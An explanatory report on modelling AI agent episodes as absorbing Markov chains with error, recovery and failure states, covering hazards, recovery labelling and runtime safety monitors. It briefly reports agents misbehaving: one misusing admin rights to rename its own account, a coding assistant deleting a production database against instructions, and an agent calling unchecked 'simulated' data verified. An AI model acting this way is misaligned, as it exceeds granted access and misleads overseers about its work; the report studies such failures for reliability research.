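# Absorbing Markov chain models of AI agent episodes with error and recovery

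## Agent episodes, steps and the chance of failure

An absorbing Markov chain is a probability model of something that moves step by step from one condition to another until it reaches a condition it cannot leave. Software engineers have used these chains since at least 1980 to estimate how reliably a program will run. More recently, researchers have applied them to AI agents, which may work on a task for hundreds of steps, make mistakes, repair some of them, and finish either with the task done or with a failure that nobody can undo. Researchers can use the probabilities of a few moves between conditions to calculate the chance that an agent gets through a given number of steps, the average time until it fails, and how much either figure would change if the agent repaired its mistakes more often.

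Here, an agent is a language model plus its harness, the software that assembles the model's input, runs the tools the model calls, tracks the current state and schedules checks. This definition comes from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study of failed agent runs. A new harness can therefore change the agent's failure rate even when the model stays the same.

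An episode is one run of an agent on one task, from its first step to its end. A step is one cycle in which the agent chooses an action and observes the result. A rollout is a recorded test episode, and a step-labelled rollout is one in which someone has labelled every step, for example as "correct" or "in error". Analysts use step-labelled rollouts to estimate a Markov chain.

Wang and colleagues retell an episode in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat and used them to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to somebody else and waited. For 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting, and the run ended with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name. The agent took 98 actions,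 but the log holds 201 events, so the episode's length depends on what counts as a step. If a step is an action with its result, the episode has 98 steps, and everything that made it fail happened in about the first 17.

Failure rates can be per step or per episode, and it is easy to confuse them. Suppose two agents each fail in 20% of their episodes, but the first agent's episodes last 10 steps and the second agent's last 200. If the chance of failure is the same at every step, the first agent fails at about 2.2% of its steps and the second at about 0.11%. The second agent is about twenty times less likely to fail at each step, but the per-episode figures do not show this. Benchmarks mostly report per-episode figures. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, also object to this practice because an average success rate cannot distinguish an agent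 that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails equally often but at random.

### Independent steps

The simplest way to calculate a task's success rate from the success rate of its steps is to assume that the task needs N steps and that each step succeeds independently with probability p. The probability that all N steps succeed is then p^N.

Even when p is high, the probability of a faultless episode falls quickly as the number of steps grows. At p = 0.99, it drops below one half at 69 steps, and is about 37% at 100 steps and roughly 1 in 23,000 at 1,000 steps. For an even chance of a faultless run of 1,000 steps, the agent could make only one error in about 1,400 steps on average. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% increases the number of steps at which the probability falls below one half from 69 to 693.

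Wang and colleagues rightly present the formula as only a baseline. One of its limitations is that it leaves out the errors agents repair. It gives the chance of a run with no errors, but the person who set the task wants it finished and may not care about mistakes along the way. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 episodes that contained at least one error. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the episodes where they recovered from every error the annotators had marked, and in 20.6% of those where they recovered from none. Under the p^N model, all 727 episodes count as failures. Easy tasks probably make both recovery and completion more likely, so the gap between the two completion rates does not measure the effect of recovery.

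It is less clear how much repair to expect. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* that an agent seldom recovers from its first mistake and rarely even notices it. If that holds for a given agent, the simple model may be more accurate than it looks.

An error can also make later errors more likely, because a language model bases each new action on a record of its earlier work, including any mistakes. Wang and colleagues collect several results that point this way. When SWE-agent, a coding agent from 2024, ran on GPT-4, 90.5% of its file edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after one failed edit. Difficulty could explain this result too, since a file that is hard to edit once may well be hard to edit again. In an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, models were given the knowledge and the plan that a task needed.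 The experimenters then planted wrong answers in the record of earlier steps, and accuracy on later steps fell. Hard tasks cannot account for this drop, because the experimenters chose where the errors went.

Linked errors can make p^N too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. Suppose 100 episodes of 100 steps each contain 100 errors in total, an error rate of 1% per step. If the errors fall independently, about 37 episodes will have none. If each error makes others more likely, so that they arrive ten to an episode, 90 episodes will have none. The error rate per step is the same in both cases, so a rate pooled over all steps is not enough to determine how many episodes contain errors. That also depends on how the errors are distributed across episodes.

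### Hazard and survival

Reliability engineers handle this with a quantity called the hazard. The hazard at step t, written h(t), is the chance that final failure occurs at step t, given that it has not occurred before. Final failure here means a failure that cannot be undone, so an error that the agent may still repair does not count. The chance of surviving N steps is the chance of getting through the first, times the chance of getting through the second having got through the first, and so on:

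S(N) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(N))

With hazards of 1%, 5% and 2% over three steps, survival is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 92%. This product has the same form as p^N but lets the factors vary. It follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds even if the steps are not independent. If the hazard is constant, the product becomes (1 − h)^N, and survival has a half-life, as in radioactive decay.

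Using the hazard instead of the error rate can greatly change an agent's estimated chance of survival. Suppose an agent makes an error on one step in a hundred and promptly repairs nine errors out of ten, but the tenth soon ruins the episode. Its hazard is near 0.1%, so its chance of survival falls to one half at around 690 steps, ten times as many as in an estimate from its error rate alone. An agent can survive without succeeding, though. The agent waiting for Alex Turner could have kept waiting for a very long time without any new disaster and without starting the server.

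The formula is always true, so it predicts nothing without values for the hazards. Each h(t) is also an average over all episodes still running at step t, and those episodes differ in condition. Suppose that at step 50, 90% of the surviving episodes are going well and face no immediate risk of failure, while the other 10% carry an unrepaired error and have a 5% chance of final failure at the next step. The hazard at step 50 is then 0.5%, which matches neither group's risk. It would be higher if more of the survivors were in error and lower if more had recovered. Predicting the hazard therefore requires tracking how many episodes are in each condition, which a Markov chain does.

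### Markov chains and absorbing states

A Markov chain consists of a list of states and, for each state, the probabilities of being in each state one step later. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the process reached it, a property called memorylessness.

LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* gives a version of the textbook example, a drunkard's walk. A man walks along a four-block stretch of street, with his home at corner 0 and a bar at corner 4. At corners 1, 2 and 3 he goes left or right with equal probability, and once he reaches home or the bar he stays there. If he is at corner 2 now, his chance of being at corner 3 next is one half, whichever direction he came from. If he tended to keep walking in the same direction, his current corner alone would not be enough to predict his next move, and the corners would not form a Markov chain.

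Home and the bar are absorbing states, which means that the process never leaves them. The three corners in between are transient states. A chain is absorbing if it has at least one absorbing state and if every transient state can lead to an absorbing one in one or more moves. Any such chain is certain to reach an absorbing state eventually. From any of the three corners, the drunkard has a one-half chance of reaching home or the bar within two moves, so the chance that he is still out after twenty moves is one half to the tenth power, or less than one in a thousand. His chance of ending up at home rather than the bar depends on where he starts. It is one half from corner 2 and three quarters from corner 1. Matrix algebra can be used to calculate these probabilities for a chain of any size.

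For an agent, the transient states might be "working correctly" and "in error", and the absorbing states "task completed" and "irreversible failure". A move from "in error" back to "working correctly" is a recovery. An agent that runs indefinitely has no completed state, so its only absorbing state is irreversible failure. Because absorption is certain, such an agent will eventually fail irreversibly if that failure is reachable and the probabilities stay fixed.

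### From program modules to agents

Kemeny and Snell, in *Finite Markov Chains* (1960, reprinted 1976), showed that two kinds of chain, absorbing and ergodic (the kind that keeps moving among its states for ever), are enough for every type of problem about finite chains, and they reduced the main calculations to simple operations on a single "fundamental matrix". Cheung (1980), in *A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model*, applied the idea to software. He observed that a program with known faults can still serve its users well if they rarely use the faulty parts, so its reliability depends on how people use it as well as on how good the parts are. As Goševa-Popstojanova, Trivedi and Mathur (2000) explain in *How Different Architecture Based Software Reliability Models Are Related?*, each module of the program is a state in Cheung's chain, and there are two absorbing states, correct output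 and failure. If a module malfunctions, the program goes straight to failure, with no intermediate error state and no chance to recover. Pham, Défago and Huynh (2014) found the same assumption in most later models of software built from components. It fits language-model agents badly, because they can make an error and continue. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) applied the absorbing chain to agents with TraceToChain, a program that groups the recorded steps of agent runs into states, estimates the chain and tests whether it fits. The paper credits Kemeny and Snell as well as Cheung, and names two other recent systems, TriCEGAR and ProbGuard, that also learn Markov models from recorded runs. Its own trials used simulated and controlled runs, and it leaves raw records from standard agent benchmarks for later work. Wang and colleagues added a small chain with an explicit recovery move, but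 they chose its probabilities for illustration rather than measuring them.

### Short tests and long deployments

Agents typically take tens to hundreds of steps per task, according to *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), and test episodes are about as long. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. They also cite a method that completed a million-step task by splitting it into small pieces, checking for errors locally and voting on answers. An agent left to look after a codebase or a company's accounts could easily take thousands of steps, far more than most tests cover.

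This matters most to someone writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, because the argument needs a failure rate for the deployment itself. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's strict target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They also list agents that failed in use after their makers had judged them capable in internal assessments. One was a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

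Suppose 95% of test episodes survive 50 steps, and the safety case concerns a deployment of 1,000 steps. If the hazard stays at its test level, about 36% of deployments will survive. If it doubles after step 50, perhaps because unrepaired errors pile up, about 14% will survive. If it halves, perhaps because the agent has got past the hard part, about 58% will. All three scenarios are consistent with the test results, so choosing between them requires a reason to expect a particular hazard at steps nobody has observed.

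## How an absorbing chain with recovery works

The smallest chain that can represent recovery has three states. Wang and colleagues call them clean, contaminated and irreversibly failed. The middle state is the one that this report calls "in error". At each step a clean agent falls into error with probability q. An agent in error returns to clean work with probability r, fails for good with probability b, and otherwise stays in error. The transition matrix sets this out with a row for the current state and a column for the state one step later:

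| From \ to | clean | in error | failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| in error | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every row adds up to 1. The 1 in the bottom right corner makes failure absorbing. The 0 in the top right corner means that a clean agent cannot fail without first spending a step in error. If a single command could take an agent straight from clean to failure, that entry would need to be positive.

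Wang and colleagues illustrate the chain with q = 0.03 and b = 0.05. They compare an agent that never recovers (r = 0) with one that has a 25% chance of recovering at each step in error (r = 0.25). The calculations below use the same values.

### Expected time to failure

The calculation starts by cutting the matrix into blocks. Q holds the moves among the transient states, here the four entries in the top left. R holds the moves from transient states into absorbing ones, here the column with 0 and b. Multiplying Q by itself n times gives Q^n, whose entries are the probabilities of being in each transient state after n steps. Adding these probabilities over all steps gives the expected number of steps spent in each state before absorption:

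N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + …

I is the identity matrix, which accounts for the starting step. The sum is the fundamental matrix N, and it equals the inverse of I − Q for the same reason that 1 + x + x² + … equals 1/(1 − x) when x is between 0 and 1. LibreTexts proves this by multiplying the sum up to Q^n by I − Q, which leaves only I − Q^(n+1). Absorption is certain, so Q^(n+1) shrinks to zero as n grows, and N(I − Q) = I.

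For the three-state chain, with one line per row:

```
Q      =  [ 1 − q      q         ]
          [ r          1 − r − b ]

I − Q  =  [  q        −q         ]
          [ −r         r + b     ]

determinant of I − Q  =  q(r + b) − qr  =  qb

N      =  1/(qb)  ×  [ r + b     q ]
                     [ r         q ]
```

The last line follows from the usual rule for inverting a two-by-two matrix: swap the entries on the main diagonal, change the sign of the other two, and divide by the determinant. The top row of N belongs to an agent that starts clean. Before it fails, it spends on average (r + b)/(qb) steps clean and 1/b steps in error. Together these make up its expected time to failure:

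T = 1/q + 1/b + r/(qb)

With no recovery, T is 33.3 + 20, or about 53 steps. With r = 0.25, the third term adds 166.7 steps, which raises T to 220.

The same result follows without matrices. A clean agent works for an average of 1/q steps, about 33, before it makes an error. The error ends in failure with probability b/(r + b) and otherwise in recovery. Without recovery, that probability is 1, so the agent makes only one error, which lasts 20 steps on average. With r = 0.25, the probability is one in six, so the agent makes six errors on average, including the one that ends in failure, and each follows about 33 clean steps. These errors last 3.3 steps each on average, so the six together also take 20 steps. In this model, then, recovery does not reduce the expected total time in error before failure, and all the steps it adds are clean.

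With an expected life of 220 steps, half of the episodes have failed by about step 153, and only 37% reach step 220. A few very long episodes pull the average up.

### Survival and the long-run hazard

The chance that an episode survives n steps, S(n), is the sum of the top row of Q^n. At step 100 it is 0.11 without recovery and 0.64 with r = 0.25. Recovery also lowers the share of episodes still running at step 100 that are in error, from more than half to about one in ten.

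The eigenvalues of Q explain more about the chain than the hundredth power of Q does. An eigenvalue is a factor by which a matrix scales a particular vector without changing its direction. Here the vector represents a mix of clean and in-error episodes. Suppose that, with r = 0.25, 90.8% of the surviving episodes are clean and 9.2% are in error. In the next step, 5% of the episodes in error fail, which is 0.46% of all surviving episodes. Enough others fall into error or recover to keep the remaining episodes in the same proportions. The number of surviving episodes is therefore multiplied by 0.9954, the largest eigenvalue of Q.

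Probability theorists call such a mix a quasi-stationary distribution. *Entropy of absorbed Markov chains* (2019) shows that if a chain starts in this mix, its chance of surviving k steps is exactly the eigenvalue to the power k. The hazard is then constant at one minus the eigenvalue. Agents start clean rather than in the mix, but they soon approach it. According to a theorem in *Quasi-Stationary Distributions for Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with constant step size* (2013), the survivors of any finite chain settle into a single mix whatever state they started from, provided that every transient state can reach every other. (That proviso fails when r = 0, although an agent that starts clean still has a hazard that settles.)

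The long-run hazard is therefore one minus the largest eigenvalue of Q. For the three-state chain it is the smaller solution h of

h² − (q + r + b)h + qb = 0

With r = 0.25 the two solutions are 0.0046 and 0.3254, so the eigenvalues are 0.9954 and 0.6746, and survival from a clean start is

S(n) = 1.0144 × 0.9954^n − 0.0144 × 0.6746^n

The second term shrinks quickly, leaving exponential decay at 0.46% per step. When the hazard is small, it is close to 1/T, which here is 1/220, or about 0.45%.

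The second eigenvalue determines how soon the hazard settles. A clean agent cannot fail at its first step, so the hazard starts at zero, then rises to 0.15% at step 2, 0.36% at step 5 and 0.45% at step 10. Each step multiplies the remaining gap to the final value by roughly the ratio of the second eigenvalue to the first, here 0.68, and by step 13 the hazard is within 1% of that value. *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes* (2011) draws the same comparison for continuous-time processes: if settling is much faster than absorption, the process reaches its steady mix long before it dies out.

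Without recovery, the eigenvalues are 0.97 and 0.95, their ratio is 0.98, and the gap eventually takes about 33 steps to halve. The long-run hazard is 3%, but the hazard at step 10 is only about 1%, so a ten-step test of this agent would show about a third of the risk it later faces. Recovery therefore lowers the long-run hazard and makes the hazard approach that level sooner, at least in a chain whose probabilities stay fixed.

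### What recovery can and cannot change

If q and b are both above zero, an agent that never stops will eventually fail even with recovery, because it keeps making errors and each one has some chance of being unrecoverable. Recovery only changes how many errors the agent is likely to survive before it fails.

The benefit of raising r is also limited, because the probabilities of recovering and of failing cannot add up to more than 1. With b = 0.05, r can be at most 0.95. An agent with that r repairs every error at the next step unless the error ends the episode at that step, and its expected life is 687 steps. Extending it further requires lowering q or b.

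The table shows the results of changing one probability at a time from a baseline of q = 0.03, b = 0.05 and r = 0.25. The first column gives any new value.

| Setting | Expected life (steps) | Long-run hazard | Survive 100 steps | Survive 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery, r = 0 | 53 | 3.00% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| Baseline | 220 | 0.46% | 64% | 1.0% |
| Errors halved, q = 0.015 | 420 | 0.24% | 79% | 9.1% |
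| Failure from error halved, b = 0.025 | 407 | 0.25% | 79% | 8.4% |
| Recovery doubled, r = 0.5 | 387 | 0.26% | 77% | 7.5% |
| Fastest possible recovery, r = 0.95 | 687 | 0.15% | 87% | 23% |

A small proportional change in r always affects expected life less than the same proportional change in q or b. At the baseline, a 1% cut in q lengthens expected life by about 0.91%, a 1% cut in b by 0.85%, and a 1% rise in r by 0.76%. The general expressions for these effects are (r + b), (r + q) and r, each divided by (q + r + b). Halving q or b from the baseline also improves survival slightly more than doubling r. Wang and colleagues conclude that long-run survival in this model depends mainly on r, which is a fair reading of their own comparison between no recovery and a good deal of it but does not hold in general.

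The effects of one-percentage-point changes differ much more. Lowering q from 0.03 to 0.02 raises survival to step 100 from 64% to 74%. Lowering b from 0.05 to 0.04 raises it to 69%, and raising r from 0.25 to 0.26 raises it only to 65%. This comparison slightly understates the value of improving recovery, because one point is a third of q and only a twenty-fifth of r. Which probability is best to improve also depends on how hard each one is to change, which the chain doesn't model. An agent with r near zero has more room to improve r than to improve anything else.

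### Adding success

So far the agent could only fail. Most agents have a task to finish, so the chain needs a second absorbing state. Let g be the probability that a clean agent completes the task at the next step, and suppose that an agent in error must recover before it can finish. The clean row then becomes: success g, error q, still clean 1 − q − g. The row for "in error" does not change. The determinant of I − Q is now qb + g(r + b), and R has two columns, one for success and one for failure. The product NR gives the probability of ending in each absorbing state. From a clean start, the probability of success before failure is

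g(r + b) / (qb + g(r + b)), which equals g / (g + qb/(r + b))

The second form is easier to read. At each clean step, the agent has probability g of finishing and probability q × b/(r + b) of making an error that eventually causes failure. The chance of success is the first probability divided by the sum of the two. With g = 0.02, an agent that never recovers succeeds in 40% of its episodes, one with r = 0.25 succeeds in 80%, and one with the fastest possible recovery succeeds in 93%. With r = 0.25, an episode lasts 44 steps on average, 40 of them clean.

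Recovery can therefore change whether a task gets done, because an agent whose task has an end can finish before it fails. If the agent never stops, recovery can only postpone failure.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses the same algebra to find the probability of success within d steps. The agent may finish at step 1, at step 2, and so on up to step d, so the formula adds up the chances:

success within d steps = top row of (I + Q + … + Q^(d−1)) × R_success = top row of (I − Q^d)N × R_success

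R_success is the column of R that leads to success. With r = 0.25 and g = 0.02, the probability of success is 55% within 50 steps, 72% within 100 and 79% within 200, and it levels off at 80%.

The same paper gives a formula for the effect of a small change to one row of Q. The change in the chance of eventual success is the expected number of visits to the altered state, times the size of the change, times the difference in the chance of success between the new destination and the old one. For example, suppose r rises from 0.25 to 0.26. The agent spends 4 steps in error on average, and its chance of eventual success is 80% from the clean state and 67% from the error state. The gain is about 4 × 0.01 × 0.13, or half a percentage point. TraceToChain's developers intend the formula for choosing which changes deserve a new benchmark run, since it is accurate only for small changes.

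*Entropy of absorbed Markov chains* proves that, once a chain has settled into its quasi-stationary mix, the time of absorption is independent of the state in which the chain ends. In the example, about 79% of the episodes that end at step 50 succeed, and so do about 79% of those that end at step 500. Real agents may well behave differently. If their long episodes fail more often than their shorter ones, a model with three fixed probabilities and a fixed g cannot describe them.

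The results of a model depend heavily on which absorbing states it includes. Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, model a language model that writes code and passes it through four stages of formal verification, the last being a proof by an automated solver. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and a failed attempt leads to another try at the same stage. The only absorbing state is "verified". Each stage takes 1/δ attempts on average, so the whole process takes 4/δ, or eight attempts when δ is one half. Every one of more than 90,000 simulated runs reached verification. This was almost inevitable, because the model has no failure state, no budget and no stage that the language model cannot pass. The simulations confirm the arithmetic, but the guarantee holds only where retrying is always possible and always has some chance of working.

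### Three meanings of "longer"

In the chain, a run can be longer in three ways, and each affects the agent's reliability differently.

Giving the agent a larger step budget for the same task never lowers its probability of success. Going from d steps to d + 1 adds the probability of succeeding at exactly step d + 1, which cannot be negative. More episodes can also fail, but only ones that would otherwise have run out of steps. This assumes that the agent works the same way whatever its budget is. An agent that knows it has 200 steps might start more ambitiously than one that knows it has 50, and that would make it a different chain.

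Alternatively, the task may need more steps. In the chain, this means a smaller g, because each clean step is less likely to be the last. With r = 0.25, success falls from 80% at g = 0.02 to 67% at g = 0.01 and 29% at g = 0.002. The agent is no worse at any single step, but it has to get through more of them to finish.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) measured this second kind of length in *Beyond pass@1*. They ran ten open-source models on 396 tasks, grouped by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. On software engineering tasks, the average share of the work completed correctly fell from 0.90 in the shortest group to 0.44 in the longest. On document processing tasks, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. One possible reason is that human time is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs, and Khanal and colleagues treat the two as separate measures. So success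 usually falls on longer tasks, but how much it falls varies a lot with the kind of work.

The number of steps in a log is also an unreliable guide. Wang and colleagues distinguish the horizon a task requires from the horizon a run realises, and point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. If episodes with more recorded steps fail more often, the errors may have caused the extra length.

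The first two meanings are easy to confuse because they share a name. Khanal and colleagues introduced the "reliability decay curve", which plots the probability that an agent succeeds on all of several repeated attempts against the duration of the task. It usually slopes downwards. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* equates this curve with the probability of success within d steps. The paper acknowledges that it keeps the benchmark's name for a cumulative probability, and it proves that this probability cannot decrease as d increases. The two curves have different horizontal axes and usually slope in opposite directions. A reader who mistook the second curve for the first would conclude that agents do better on longer tasks.

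Finally, an agent may operate continuously, with no task to complete. The model is then the three-state chain without g, and survival falls towards zero. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) recorded 357 agent runs, built a chain of this type from 285 of them, and kept the other 72 for testing. The chain's states are levels of risk, and its only absorbing state is a safety violation, such as sending confidential data outside the company. They calculate that the probability of eventual violation is 1 from every other state, and conclude that any agent left unsupervised indefinitely will commit a violation.

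Failure is certain in both chains because neither has any other way to end. The modellers attribute this certainty to a rule in their model that an agent's exposure to sensitive data and its use of powerful tools can never go down, but the three-state chain lets an agent return to clean work any number of times, and failure is still certain. Of the 357 runs, 171 finished without a violation, an outcome that a chain with a "task finished" state could represent. For an agent that stops when its work is done, the figure of 1 results from the modellers' choice of states.

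For an agent that runs forever, the figure is correct but of little use, because it is the same for careful and reckless agents. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore use powers of the transition matrix to calculate the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps. For example, an agent starting in a state of mild risk has a 46.3% probability of a violation within five steps.

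## What counts as an error, a recovery and a final failure

An analyst estimates q, r and b by counting moves between labelled steps, so the estimates depend on where the labels change. Two reasonable labelling rules can give recovery probabilities of 0.09 and 0.67 for the same log.

### Fault, error and failure

In everyday speech, "mistake" can mean a bad decision, the damage it does, or the bad result. Wang and colleagues use separate terms from dependability engineering. A fault is a candidate cause of an error, an error is a deviation in state, and a failure occurs when the system doesn't deliver what it was supposed to. In the Alex Turner episode, the fault was the agent's decision to alter the staff directory instead of searching it. One error was that the directory now listed two people called Alex Turner, and another was the agent's false belief that it had asked the real one for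 the address. The failure was that the run ended with no repository and no server.

For the chain, the states can be defined as follows:

| State | When an episode is in it |
|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing in the environment, or in the agent's plans and beliefs, departs from what the task requires |
| In error | Something does depart from it, whether or not anyone has noticed, and the agent can still put it right |
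| Success | The agent has stopped, the required outcome holds, and the agent broke no rule on the way |
| Safe stop | The agent has given up or handed over to a person without breaking a rule |
| Final failure | The agent has violated a requirement and can no longer put it right, because the effect is irreversible or because the episode is over |

The state has to include the agent's beliefs. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs, and in 71 of them the first error was in the agent's plan or its knowledge of the task. Only two runs first went wrong in the external environment, so a labeller who inspected only files and databases would date most of these errors too late.

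The two routes to final failure should also be distinguished. In 72 of the 95 runs the agents delivered a wrong result, and in the other 23 they never answered. In 92 of the 95, no action touched a system that anyone else used. These failures almost always became final because the episode ended. An estimate of b from such runs mostly measures how often agents stop with an error unrepaired, so it is a poor guide to how often an agent with a company credit card will do something irreversible.

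### Labelling a recovery

ReInBench, the dataset behind *When to Intervene?*, has explicit rules for labelling errors in runs on websites and desktop applications. Labellers mark up to three steps for each error. Onset is the first step at which the error appears in the log. Recognition is the first step at which the agent acknowledges the error or does something specifically to correct it. Recovery is the first step at which the observed state shows that the error, or the obstacle it created for the task, is gone, according to a criterion the labellers wrote for that error. An agent can recover by undoing the mistake or by finding another route that works.

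In one of the runs, an agent looking up a flight selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 and typed "SEA" into it at step 4. It noticed the mistake at step 5 and reopened the airline's page at step 8. Onset is step 3, recognition is step 5 and recovery is step 8. Step 8 would still count as a recovery even if the agent never finished the rest of the task.

Some recoveries have no recognition step. In the paper's example, an agent has already established which of two products meets the user's requirements but keeps switching between their pages. It eventually picks the right one and moves on without mentioning that it was repeating itself.

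Two further rules cover how to count errors in a log. Failed repair attempts count as part of the original error, but the same mistake counts as a new error if it returns after a verified recovery. Two language models apply the rules independently, and three researchers then check every label. When the models disagree, the researchers reread the whole run and decide the labels together.

Suppose an agent enters figures in the wrong column at step 11, notices at step 13, tries twice to move them and fails, then succeeds at step 16. It makes the same mistake at step 20, notices at step 21 and corrects it at step 22. The table classifies this log under four sets of rules. The last column gives the expected life in the three-state chain with q = 0.03 and b = 0.05.

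| Rule | Errors | Recovered | Steps in error | r | Expected life (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReInBench's rules | 2 | 2 | 7 | 0.29 | 244 |
| Each failed repair is a new error | 4 | 2 | 7 | 0.29 | 244 |
| A repeated mistake continues the old error | 1 | 1 | 11 | 0.09 | 114 |
| Recognition counts as recovery | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 498 |

The rule about failed repairs halves the share of errors that the agent recovers from but does not change r, because the agent is in error at the same seven steps. The other two changes affect r a lot, and in practice they would also change q and b, which the table holds fixed. For instance, if recognition counted as recovery, a failure between noticing an error and repairing it would be a direct transition from the clean state to failure, which the three-state chain does not allow.

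ReInBench reports the share of errors that agents recover from. The corresponding quantity in the chain is r/(r + b), but the two are equal only if every unrecovered error ends in final failure. ReInBench counts an error as unrecovered if the log ends before the agent repairs it, and some of those agents might have repaired the error with more steps.

### Hard cases

An agent that notices an error and does not fix it is still in error. In 19 of Wang and colleagues' failed runs, an agent acknowledged evidence against its belief but carried on anyway. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In 34 runs, the agents responded to a problem, usually with a new plan or a retry, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same loop came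 back in another form. All of these runs failed, so they cannot show how often noticing an error leads to repair. They do show why a recovery criterion should describe the repaired state, because an apology or a new plan is easy to mistake for a recovery.

Suppose an agent saves a report in the wrong folder, then saves it again in the right one without deleting the first copy. ReInBench's criterion would probably count this as a recovery, since nothing obstructs the task any longer. That seems right if the spare copy is in a temporary folder. If the folder is public, or a later step reads from it, the agent is still in error. Wang and colleagues point out that a check of the final state misses side effects it does not specifically test for, so a run that deleted data can still count as solved. A careful criterion would therefore also cover anything the error left behind that could affect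 later steps or break a rule.

Sent messages and payments are harder to classify because nobody can recall them. An irreversible action is not necessarily a failure, since an email with a typo is usually harmless. A duplicate payment is a final failure if the task forbids paying twice. If the task only requires the accounts to balance at the end, the duplicate is an error that a refund can repair, although the refund may fail.

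A payment log can also make a failure look like a recovery. Wang and colleagues cite UndoBench, a test in which an agent's action took effect but the confirmation was lost. Simply retrying duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. After a duplicated payment, the agent's log would show a failed call followed by a successful one, even though the customer had paid twice. Labeling such a step correctly requires checking the payment service's records. Labels can also count harmless actions as violations. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that their classifier registers an email sent after access to sensitive data but cannot inspect what the email contained.

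An agent is in error from the step at which it forms a false belief, even if nobody has noticed. In the larger of the two collections that Wang and colleagues annotated, the typical fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the typical delay before it became visible was 67% of the run's length. Suppose a false belief forms at step 10, leads to a visibly wrong action at step 40, and causes final failure at step 42. The agent spent 32 steps in error counting from the belief, which gives b = 0.03, but only two counting from the visible mistake, which gives b = 0.5. Counting from the belief is correct for the chain, but a labeller can usually identify that step only in hindsight, so a live monitor could not rely on it.

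Even in hindsight, where an error begins depends on the definition. Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest deviation that led to the failure. Human labellers had previously marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The two sets of labels matched in 40 of 88 runs. In another 37, Wang and colleagues marked an earlier step, by a median of three steps.

### Step limits and crashes

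Many benchmarks count a run that reaches its step limit as a failure. In *Robotouille*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues (2025) tested agents in a simulated kitchen and stopped any run that took more than 1.5 times the smallest possible number of steps. They also measured how far each failed run was from its goal. For their best agent, on tasks without cooking delays, about 45% of failed runs ended further from the goal than they had started, and only about 13% ended with less than half of the work left. A nearly finished run and one that moved away from the goal both count as failures, though only the first was likely to benefit from a few more steps.

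How to treat the step limit depends on the deployment. If the deployed agent will have the same limit of d steps, running out of steps is a real outcome, and the relevant quantity is the probability of success within d steps. A "timed out" state with a fixed probability of entry at each step would model this poorly, because the limit ends all unfinished runs at exactly step d, whatever state the agent is in. If the deployed agent will have more steps, a run that reaches the limit is censored, meaning that the agent had neither finished nor failed by step d and its eventual outcome is unknown.

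Wang and colleagues add that a stop counts as censoring only if it is unrelated to the risk of failure. Stopping a run at a fixed budget usually qualifies, but a harness's decision to shut an agent down when it starts repeating itself does not, because it selects runs that were already going badly.

The definitions also need to cover crashes. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of 58 runs of one multi-agent system crashed because the model provider's content filter rejected a call. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. If "agent" means model plus harness, these crashes are final failures of the agent. They should still have their own label, since an analyst may want to exclude them when estimating the same system's reliability with another provider.

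### Rules, predicates and clusters

ReInBench relies on people to apply written rules. Dhodapkar and Pishori's chain uses software instead, which applies twelve ordered rules to assign a risk level based on the data an agent has seen, the tools it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Anyone can read such rules and object to them, but the software can use only the data it records.

*ProbGuard* (Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) builds states from predicates, which are statements about the environment that are either true or false at each step. In its household example, a robot must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. This rule needs three predicates: the stove is on, the robot is in the kitchen, and the time away has reached the limit. Each combination of true and false is a possible state, which gives at most eight. The developers remove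 states that cannot occur and moves that are impossible. In the self-driving version, a car that has collided cannot go on to reach its destination, so collision is absorbing. The program then counts moves between the remaining states. For instance, 31 of the 184 moves from "stove off, robot in kitchen" led to "stove on", a probability of about 17%.

Predicates can also encode some history. One traffic rule requires a car to start moving within 100 control cycles of a green light if the way is clear. Whether the car is about to break that rule depends on how long it has waited, which the predicate "the light is green" does not record. ProbGuard therefore adds a countdown to the state, so a car with 90 cycles left and a car with one left are in different states.

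A program can evaluate predicates while the agent runs, without a labeller. When ProbGuard's developers used the chain to warn a household agent of danger, the share of unsafe runs fell from 41% to 14%, while task completion fell from 59% to 48%. But predicates about the environment leave out the agent's beliefs. The chain assigns the same state to a robot that wrongly thinks the stove is off and one that knows it is on, although the second is far more likely to go back and turn it off. The developers acknowledge that overly coarse predicates can break the Markov property, and that their statistical guarantees do not cover the resulting error.

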